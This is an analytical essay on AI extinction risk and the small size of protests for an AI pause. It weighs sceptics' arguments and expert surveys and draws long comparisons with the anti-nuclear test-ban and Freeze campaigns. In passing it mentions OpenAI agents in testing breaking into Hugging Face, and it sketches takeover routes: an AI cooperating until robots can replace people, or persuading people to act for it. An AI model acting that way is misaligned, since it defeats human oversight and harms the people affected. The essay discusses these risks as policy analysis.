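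This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but it is less reassuring over several decades. A system that needed people only until robots could replace them would have a reason to cooperate until then. People would also have to notice each step towards that replacement and choose to stop, and a company that automates a factory probably sees it only as a way to save money.

Richards and colleagues also suggest that most AI researchers don't believe the argument, since anyone who did should want to stop all AI research. But some people believe it and continue doing AI research. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at around 10%, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* (2026).

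GZERO finds warnings about AI risk vague. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of AI, and when pressed on how it would end humanity, he mentioned a new virus and attacks on infrastructure. GZERO thinks such events could kill people without ending civilisation. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* also asks for the actual pathways to catastrophe and predicts that most will resemble older risks with fairly ordinary remedies.

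Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without knowing which moves will beat them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that many real tasks are like chess. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they repeat a prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, disputes both parts of the prediction. The part about persuasion matters most here, because an AI that could talk people into almost anything could act through them without waiting for robots.

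### A real danger but not an emergency

Narayanan and Kapoor first argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society will have many chances to intervene between an invention and its effects.

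This argument works better for jobs than for safety. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. An AI that escapes doesn't have to wait either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so the harm came before any release.

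They would respond to misuse by building resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, for instance by fixing software flaws faster. They prefer this to what they call extraordinary measures. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

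A pause would restrict companies in advance. But a company that loses control of its own system is responsible for the result, unlike one whose customer misuses a product, so the objection that restrictions burden companies unfairly is weaker for extinction risk than for misuse. A treaty ratified by legislatures would also be normal lawmaking. When marchers in San Francisco asked their mayor to declare a state of emergency, their request was closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor object to.

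They also doubt that governments could enforce a halt. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals can catch up within months. To enforce a halt, governments might have to restrict openly released models, then access to other models, and then researchers' movements. Campaigners for a treaty reply that training frontier AI takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few factories can make.

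In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats one of several "valid things to worry about" and welcomes research on them. He and Kapoor also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued that superintelligence would be dangerous but was a remote possibility. It said that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It concluded that researchers had plenty of time and should mostly work on more urgent harms.

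That evidence is less convincing now. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much it would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be. But an August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, included in *At a glance*, the list of their essays, reports early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research. Sceptics can still say that the danger is uncertain, but they have less reason than in 2025 to call it distant.

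### The suspicion that alarm serves the companies

AI companies could gain from some kinds of alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and GZERO Media points out that describing a product as all-powerful may excite investors. A slowdown would also suit companies that are struggling to finance and build data centres. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that companies that promise extraordinary abilities can make themselves indispensable advisers on their own regulation. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe.

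Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) suggests that the technology companies have promoted a myth of their own genius so successfully that they now believe it themselves. In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains that reporters treat people in the industry as the experts and either ignore its critics or label them sceptics.

Eastman (2026) goes further in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, describing the San Francisco protests of September 2026 as part of a manufactured panic.

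The evidence suggests that AI companies benefit from sincere fears more than it suggests that they invented them. Companies and groups that warn about AI do have financial links, as Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But MIRI's researchers were warning about AI long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and PauseAI has spent less in three years than many companies spend on one advertising campaign. OpenAI's president also helped to fund a political network that opposes strict rules, which would be odd if the company wanted public fear to lead to such rules.

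ITWeb's comparison with tobacco also fits poorly, because tobacco companies hid the dangers of their product, while AI companies warn publicly about theirs. A company's motives tell us little about the danger, since a company can profit from fear of a real threat, as locksmiths do from fear of burglary. A listener can reasonably discount a chief executive's warning, but should then pay more attention to people such as Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

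### Disagreement among experts

People with no stake in the companies disagree too. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. A forecast that moves 13 years in one year isn't much use for planning, although a move to an earlier date isn't reassuring either.

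The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5%. When the survey asked only about such outcomes caused by losing control of AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is just one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many were guessing.

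In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, AI experts spent months exchanging arguments with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end.

| Who made the estimate | When | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI within ten years | About 10% |
| AI researchers, median | Late 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% |
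| AI experts in the tournament, median | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, median | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

The institute then brought 11 sceptics and 11 worried people together for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass human abilities by then, but they mainly disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

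The surveys are a few years old, and opinions may have shifted since. According to Brookings, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported in March 2025 that 76% of 475 researchers thought simply scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. Those researchers could still expect it to come from new methods, which companies keep developing.

Someone with no training in AI can't settle a dispute that specialists could not settle in eight weeks. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, says it had been rational to respond to the opposing camps by covering one's eyes and ears. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who does follow the subject, writes in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that he is "done reacting to hypotheticals".

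Waiting makes sense if better evidence will arrive soon and there will still be time to act on it. A patient whose surgeons disagree about a risky operation can reasonably wait three months for another scan if the illness isn't spreading. People who fear superintelligence think that waiting for better evidence would leave it too late to act, because they expect the decisive evidence to be a system that nobody can switch off.

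### People who worry about AI and use it

Many people who say they worry about AI also find it useful. By July 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to a study by OpenAI researchers and academic economists. In a Pew Research Center survey published that September, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, but nearly three-quarters would let it help them at least a little with everyday activities.

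People who hold this view may be judging AI by what they have seen it do. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, most American doctors use AI, but often to transcribe their notes, and only about 12% reported in 2024 that they asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis. A doctor who regularly corrects a transcription program's mistakes may find it hard to fear later systems. That experience is weak evidence about superintelligence, but most people have even weaker evidence for urgency.

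A pause would let people keep the AI they already have, but someone who likes that AI may still feel out of place at a march where the speakers condemn the technology in general. One marcher in London felt this way in February 2026.

### Small chances of very large losses

Campaigners reply that an unlikely event can justify action if the loss is large enough. People insure houses that will probably never burn down.

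An example with invented figures shows when a lower extinction risk would justify a pause in AI development. Suppose a ten-year pause removed a quarter of the risk but delayed medical advances that would have saved six million lives a year. The delay would result in 60 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would have to reduce the risk by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives on average, so the risk without a pause would have to be 3%. The example ignores the different periods that the estimates cover.

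| Extinction risk without a pause | Reduction, in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Lives lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Hubinger) | 2.5 | 200 million | 60 million |
| 3% (AI experts in the tournament) | 0.75 | 60 million | 60 million |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.095 | 7.6 million | 60 million |

Hubinger's estimate would favour the pause and the superforecasters' would count against it, although the reasoning is the same.

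If we also count future generations, which might include 100 trillion people, the pause would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by less than one in a million. Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other concern.

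The same reasoning can also support building AI faster. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that advanced AI might save humanity from an asteroid, a new virus or runaway climate change, so banning it could be fatal. When the probability that AI destroys humanity and the probability that it saves humanity are both tiny, nobody can say which is larger.

This is a strong objection to acting on a one-in-a-million chance. It is weak against a 5% or 10% chance, since people take precautions against much smaller risks every day. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject those figures too. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that there are no past AI-caused extinctions from which to estimate the risk, as insurers do with house fires. That is true, but a government without a reliable number still has to decide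 what to do, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were low.

### Earlier warnings and the cost of emergency measures

Expert disagreement has sometimes delayed action that proved right. In 1925 the United States Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol after workers making the additive died. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist, warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Robert Kehoe, who worked for the industry, wanted proof of harm before the government acted. The government let sales continue and did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s, after which lead levels in Americans' blood fell steeply.

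Sceptics can answer with the swine flu of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The vaccine seems to have caused roughly 400 extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse people, or about one for every 100,000 people vaccinated. Such examples exist on both sides, so they mostly show that disagreement alone is a poor reason either to act or to wait.

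Forecasters have a worse record on AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Fist and colleagues describe AI in 2026 as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, and say its abilities are doubling every seven months in software and every five months in cybersecurity.

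Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never expected that abilities would stop improving, only that the effects would take time. They say neither a breakthrough tomorrow nor a disappointing model should change anyone's confidence in their view. This is consistent, but it means people have to test the view in other ways, such as by checking the predictions about forecasting and persuasion.

Emergency measures can also outlast the emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let her extend emergency powers indefinitely, until the state's supreme court struck it down. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) proposes that states set limits before anyone declares an emergency over AI. In *Locked Down*, Leicht takes the security risks seriously but fears that governments will respond by giving control of frontier AI to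 intelligence agencies or political appointees, an outcome that campaigners worried about concentrated power would be unlikely to welcome.

Fist and colleagues propose measures that would be worthwhile even if automated AI research proved harmless, such as giving the government more information about that research and developing technology to verify agreements. They aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they think governments will lose the option unless they prepare now. Their argument seems the best answer to people who want to wait, but it gives those people little reason to march, since officials and engineers would do most of the work.

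### Who would mobilise, and when

If sceptics are right about the public, we would expect most people who campaign about extinction to think it both likely and near, such as AI company employees and people who have read about the subject for years. We would expect everyone else to act mainly on harms they can already see, and the nurses' strike and the data-centre votes fit that prediction well. More organisers would recruit some extra marchers but soon run out of convinced people, and better slogans would achieve even less. We would expect turnout to rise when experts begin to agree or when AI does serious damage that nobody can blame on misuse or poor security.

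If people distrusted the companies, they would instead protest against them over jobs, electricity or data, and a chief executive's warning might make them less likely to join a march about extinction. The November 2026 elections, which included votes against data centres, partly fit this pattern. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster who wants Congress to act on AI, estimates in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the voters' backlash.

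However, disbelief can't be the whole explanation. In a poll that the Cato Institute cites, 17% of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity. That would be about 45 million adults, but the marches have drawn only hundreds. Some respondents may have answered carelessly, or may not expect extinction for several centuries. Researchers could test this by asking people how likely they think extinction is and when they expect it, then inviting them all to sign a real petition. If those who expect extinction within ten years were hardly more likely to sign than those who think it will never happen, something other than doubt would be keeping them from acting.

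## The comparison with the campaigns against nuclear weapons

The threat that nuclear weapons pose to all of humanity has twice brought out far bigger crowds than the few hundred people who march about AI. Between 1957 and 1963, campaigners in several countries demanded an end to nuclear tests, and in the early 1980s millions of people supported a freeze on the arms race. In the years between, the superpowers built more destructive weapons, but hardly anyone marched against them.

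### The campaign against nuclear tests

Open-air hydrogen bomb tests harmed people even in peacetime. Fallout from an American test in 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away, and one of them died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the following year. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in wheat and milk, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a history of American attitudes to the bomb. The body treats strontium-90 like calcium, so growing children store it in their bones and teeth.

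The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, began with a meeting of 27 people in New York in June 1957. According to Pace University's history of the period, they chose one aim, an international test ban. A year later SANE had about 25,000 members and more than 100 chapters, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. One of its advertisements showed Benjamin Spock, who had written a famous book on childcare, frowning at a small girl under the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In May 1960 SANE drew 17,000 people to a rally at Madison Square Garden, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations.

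The chemist Linus Pauling collected the signatures of 11,021 scientists from 49 countries, including more than 200 from the Soviet Union, on a petition for an agreement to stop all nuclear tests. *Time* complained that the petition did not mention inspections. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held its first public meeting in February 1958, with the philosopher Bertrand Russell as president and the clergyman John Collins as chairman. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* describes overflow crowds at the meeting, which was held in a hall in Westminster.

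Women Strike for Peace started in Washington in 1961 and soon organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities. In St. Louis, a citizens' committee asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth and measured the strontium-90 in them. Past Daily says the frightening results helped to bring about a moratorium on tests and then a treaty, but the moratorium began in 1958, three years before the committee published its first results. Still, the survey could show parents evidence of the danger in their own children's teeth, which few campaigns can do.

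By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted the moratorium on nuclear testing to continue. The Soviet Union broke it in 1961, and the United States soon resumed testing as well. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to war. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, under water and in space. It allowed tests underground, where the two sides could not agree on inspections.

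### The quiet years

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%. When pollsters asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 2% mentioned nuclear war and 63% mentioned Vietnam. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, disbanded after only 25 attended its 1964 convention.

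Nuclear testing and weapons production continued. Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, though the earlier period included a moratorium of almost three years. By later estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 30,000 in 1980.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed this silence to "psychic numbing", meaning that people deadened their feelings about nuclear war because they could not otherwise get on with their lives. Boyer found the idea suggestive but pointed out that it could not explain why concern rose and fell. His objection also applies to the theory that people ignore warnings about AI because they avoid thinking about death. People avoided thinking about death in 1961 and 1982 too, but they still marched against nuclear weapons in those years.

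Boyer preferred explanations based on changing circumstances. The treaties looked like progress, and underground tests were out of sight. Officials promised a golden age of cheap nuclear power. Strategists argued that neither side would attack if it was certain of retaliation. This made the arms race sound stable, and few outsiders understood the subject well enough to challenge them. The Vietnam War, which was killing people every day, took up most of the activists' time.

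Some of the calm was reasonable, since relations between the superpowers had improved and war had probably become less likely. But the treaty had also removed the harm that brought people into the campaign, and most of them left once their children's milk was safe. Campaigners who start with AI's present-day harms could likewise lose most of their supporters once those harms are fixed.

Campaigners on AI risk may also find that opponents of one danger do not want to be associated with people worried about another. In the late 1970s, demonstrations against nuclear power grew very large. Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement versus Reagan* puts attendance at one in Washington at 150,000. The organisers of these demonstrations often shunned campaigners against nuclear weapons as politically compromised or eccentric.

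### The Freeze

The next campaign took its demand from Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher. In April 1980 she and three peace groups published a *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, the *Call* attracted little attention until that November, when voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts approved a freeze. The freeze won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted, the historian Wittner says in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. The same districts had voted for Ronald Reagan, who was promising to build more weapons.

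The movement's leaders had not wanted a vote so early. Forsberg's plan, which ran to 1984, was to win over peace groups, then churches, unions and other large organisations, then the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics. But the early result gave local activists a method to copy. They took freeze resolutions to town meetings and city councils, and in March 1982 the freeze won at 159 of the 180 Vermont town meetings that considered it.

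On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people marched to Central Park in New York. That autumn the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in all but Arizona. Including simultaneous local votes, about a third of the American electorate could vote on it. Polls in 1982 and 1983 put support at about 72%.

Congress was harder to persuade. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but amendments had made its meaning unclear. The Senate rejected a similar resolution. According to Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022), the campaign had planned to build support in more districts before seeking legislation, but felt obliged to back the resolutions when sympathetic politicians introduced them sooner.

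On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues say it mobilised the public. But by then most Americans already supported a freeze, and the Central Park march had taken place 17 months earlier. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions. The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

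The Democrats adopted the freeze for the 1984 election and lost heavily. The campaign then shrank, and the superpowers never negotiated a freeze. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev instead signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to Brookings (2016).

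### What brought so many people out

The test-ban campaign could point to the bodily harm from fallout, which parents could understand. The Freeze had no equivalent, since no nuclear weapon had gone off in a war since 1945. Its supporters reacted to what their government said and did. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, said the United States might fire a nuclear weapon in Europe as a demonstration. Officials told cities to plan for mass evacuation. In September 1981, 70% of Americans told Gallup that nuclear war was a real possibility, and 30% thought the chances were good or that it was certain.

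That is encouraging for people who warn about AI, because it suggests that a movement can grow without visible victims. The leaders of AI companies have made statements at least as alarming as Haig's, but Haig was describing a weapon that everyone knew worked.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. Schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War, so they could relate a film about nuclear war to their own lives. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI takeover. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because more people remembered the war in 1970, when they were not marching against the bomb, than in 1982, when they were. Memories probably made the danger easier to believe once something else had drawn attention to it.

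Support from existing organisations seems at least as important. The Freeze won the support of the National Council of Churches, most large Protestant denominations, the Synagogue Council of America, 25 national trade unions, and associations of nurses and university women. In 1983 the Catholic bishops called for bilateral agreements to halt new weapons, in almost the same words as Forsberg. People who heard about the Freeze in church already knew others who would travel to the New York demonstration, whereas campaigners warning of extinction from AI have mostly had to recruit strangers one at a time.

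Both campaigns also made a short demand. Forsberg said hers had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. A pause in AI training is about as easy to explain, so the lack of a simple demand is probably not why the AI marches are small.

### The bilateral demand and the fear of falling behind

Campaigners who ask only their own country to disarm can expect the objection that its enemies will gain an advantage. CND was open to this objection from the start, because its founders wanted Britain to give up nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, according to The Spectator (1963). In 1979, several American peace groups were in a similar position because they were asking the United States alone to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, most Americans would agree with them.

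She was right about the public. Under a bilateral freeze neither country would have to stop unless the other did, so a voter who distrusted the Soviet Union could support it. Opponents still objected. Reagan said the freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail" and that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, a claim the FBI's report did not support. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, still describes the freeze as unilateral. It also notes the more serious difficulty that the Soviet Union had missiles that could hit every European capital and NATO had nothing similar in place, so a freeze would have preserved the Soviet advantage.

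The Soviet Union might also have cheated, but the Federation of American Scientists argued that extra weapons added little, because the equivalent of 400 one-megaton bombs could devastate either country. If each side had 10,000 such bombs and one secretly built another 500, that side could destroy the other about 26 times over instead of 25.

Opponents of a pause in AI argue that it would give China the lead, and it might well do so if only American companies paused. A treaty that stopped both countries would answer this objection, as Forsberg's wording did for the nuclear freeze, and the San Francisco protesters of November 2026 asked for one. It would still be uncertain whether China would sign and whether inspectors would notice if either country cheated.

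A country could gain much more by cheating on an AI treaty than on a nuclear one. If it secretly trained a superintelligence, it might have the only one in the world, which could matter far more than another 500 bombs. But it would gain only if it could control the system. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could, its people would die with everyone else, and neither country would want to win the race. So people who argue about China are often really arguing about whether superintelligence can be controlled. A treaty would be most stable if both governments believed that it can't, whether or not they were right.

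A country that is ahead risks less by stopping. In a January 1962 letter reproduced by the Zinn Education Project, Pauling urged President Kennedy not to resume tests in the atmosphere. He pointed out that the United States had carried out about twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and still had "a great lead". The country behind would have less reason to stop, because it would be agreeing to stay behind. Forsberg's *Call* stressed that the superpowers were already roughly equal. An American lead in AI would make a pause safer for the United States but less attractive to China, so campaigners may need to offer China something in return.

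### Quarrels inside the movement

Days before SANE's rally in May 1960, Senator Thomas Dodd accused the group of harbouring communists and summoned one of the organisers. SANE's leaders wanted politicians to take them seriously, so they barred communists from membership and made the New York chapters apply for new charters. Pauling and others resigned in protest, and the student branch broke away. Falzone (2012) says many members left for more radical groups, and EBSCO calls the effects on SANE "disastrous".

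The quarrel and purge at SANE weren't disastrous for the antinuclear cause, at least not immediately. Boyer says that marches and petitions increased after the purge. Women Strike for Peace appeared the next year, and 5,000 students went to Washington in February 1962. The test ban followed in 1963. According to EBSCO, SANE's membership fell faster after the ban, so the group may have lost as many members because of that success as because of the quarrel.

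Boyer thinks the purge did its worst damage later. Young activists who despised SANE's caution went on to lead the student movement of the 1960s, which paid little attention to nuclear weapons. Older campaigners disliked them too, and by 1967 the two generations had almost stopped speaking. That year SANE split over Vietnam. Spock and others drew it towards the most radical part of the antiwar movement, and two of its leading figures, Norman Cousins and Donald Keys, resigned. In 1969 it dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name. Some PauseAI members fear that newcomers will similarly change their group's purpose. SANE's leaders had a good reason to shift their focus, though, because the Vietnam War was already killing thousands of people and a nuclear war might never happen.

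The British movement split over whether to break the law. In 1960 Russell decided that CND's lawful marches were not working and, without telling Collins, helped to set up the Committee of 100, which organised mass civil disobedience. He resigned as CND's president before the Committee's launch that October, according to CND. In September 1961 a court jailed Russell, then 89, for a week, and over 12,000 people joined a banned sit-down in London. The government then arrested all six of the Committee's employees, who received sentences of 12 to 18 months, and only 7,000 people came to its protests in December. One leading member complained that the Committee had become "a public spectacle" that entertained a hostile majority.

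Collins blamed the Committee for "the disruption of unity" when he resigned in 1964. In its account, CND also blames the threat of prison. This seems fair, because turnout dropped straight after the arrests. CND's lawful Easter marches still attracted tens of thousands of people in 1961 and 1962. Its conference had congratulated the Committee in March 1961, and Russell's trial brought publicity to the whole movement. Later in the decade, protests about Vietnam overshadowed CND, as they had overshadowed SANE.

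Neither quarrel stopped people from marching while they were afraid. The quarrels probably did more harm after the fear faded, when the groups needed loyal members to keep going.

### The dispute over the movement's influence

Wittner, who has long been active in peace groups, believes the Freeze achieved much more than it seemed to. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His communications director, David Gergen, later recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, led a group from several departments and the CIA to campaign against it.

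These recollections are good evidence that the Freeze worried the White House, because the officials had little reason to flatter the campaign. One conservative activist complained that the peace movement had taken over the administration's agenda, though Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, thinks he exaggerated.

Leffler (2018), in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, gives most of the credit to Gorbachev and some to Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which many of his advisers disliked. The Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces that wish to the 1940s. If so, protesters did not give him the idea, but they may have given him a political reason to act on it. In the autumn of 1983, he told Secretary of State George Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear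 weapons. Wittner reads this as a response to pressure, but it could equally show that Reagan was looking for an opportunity to pursue abolition.

Others credit NATO's strategy for the INF Treaty. In 1979 NATO offered to negotiate limits on medium-range missiles in Europe and threatened to deploy its own if the talks failed. Kieninger describes the underlying view that successful arms control had to begin with a build-up. On that account, if the protesters had stopped NATO's deployment, Moscow would have had less reason to give up its own missiles. The treaty confused German activists, according to The Nation, because they had lost their fight against the deployment in 1983.

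The order of events fits none of these accounts perfectly.

| Date | Protest | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Huge marches in Western Europe; the Freeze still growing | Reagan proposes that both sides give up medium-range missiles in Europe |
| June 1982 | Central Park march | Talks continue without agreement |
| November 1983 | Protests on both sides of the Atlantic | NATO begins deployment; Soviet negotiators walk out |
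| March 1985 | The Freeze much weaker | Gorbachev takes power |
| December 1987 | The Freeze merges with SANE | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |

The talks failed when protest was at its height, so protest alone wasn't enough. The treaty came after Gorbachev took power, on terms close to those Reagan had proposed in 1981. But Reagan made that proposal while European governments, facing large protests, were pressing him to negotiate, so the protesters may have helped lead him to it. Gorbachev also told an American newspaper that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups. He was perhaps being gracious, but he did meet the movement's leaders often.

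Some campaigners are more sceptical than the historians. NuclearBan.US's *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty* says that American nuclear policy did not change between 1981 and 1984, and gives more credit to later boycotts of weapons companies. This account understates activists' influence in Congress. Cortright, who led SANE at the time, says a campaign against the MX missile helped to cut the number deployed from 200 to 50. This influence is easier to demonstrate than influence on a treaty, because members of Congress vote on specific budgets and answer to their own voters.

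The British campaign shows how a government can notice public opposition without changing its policy. According to CND, the Cabinet worried in July 1960 that the public would not accept an American submarine base at Holy Loch in Scotland, so it wanted a say over any use of the submarines' missiles. The Americans refused, and the base opened anyway.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

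The Freeze showed that people will march about extinction. It grew from a pamphlet to a march of at least 750,000 people in 26 months. That speed makes PauseAI's hope of building a large movement in under two years look less far-fetched, although PauseAI lacks the churches and unions that did much of the Freeze's recruiting.

AI campaigners could copy the Freeze's use of local votes. Voters in Massachusetts towns could ask their state's officials to press the White House for a treaty with the Soviet Union, even though no town could sign one itself. People who want a treaty with China could put a similar question on local ballots, and a series of wins would show politicians that voters supported it. The Freeze held its first votes 19 months before its great march, whereas AI campaigners have mostly started with marches.

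The comparison is weaker in other ways. Everyone agreed that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy cities, while many experts doubt that superintelligence is coming soon or would be uncontrollable. Hundreds of millions of people also use AI, whereas few Americans had any use for nuclear weapons. Boyer thought that hopes for nuclear power had distracted people from the bomb, even though a reactor is plainly different from a missile. The AI that people find useful and the AI they fear may come from the same company and the same training run.

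Campaigners against nuclear weapons could also try again after a failure. The arms race continued for 17 years after 1963 without a nuclear war, and a new generation took up the cause. SANE waited six years for a partial test ban, and Forsberg's supporters waited more than seven for a treaty different from the one they had asked for. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within one or two years would need to succeed much faster, and by their own account they would get only one attempt.

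## The comparison with ozone depletion and climate change

Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first warning, though hardly anyone had marched for it. Millions of people have marched over climate change, yet global carbon dioxide emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2019, the year of the biggest marches. In both cases, gases from many countries build up in the atmosphere and no country can stop the damage alone. The outcomes differed mostly because of who made the gases, what could replace them and who had to pay. AI resembles ozone depletion in some of these ways and climate change in others.

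### From the spray can to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and especially spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth from most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The chlorine atom survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Other researchers had already estimated that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

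DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence. It had a point, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. It also promised to stop making the gases if credible research showed they were a serious danger.

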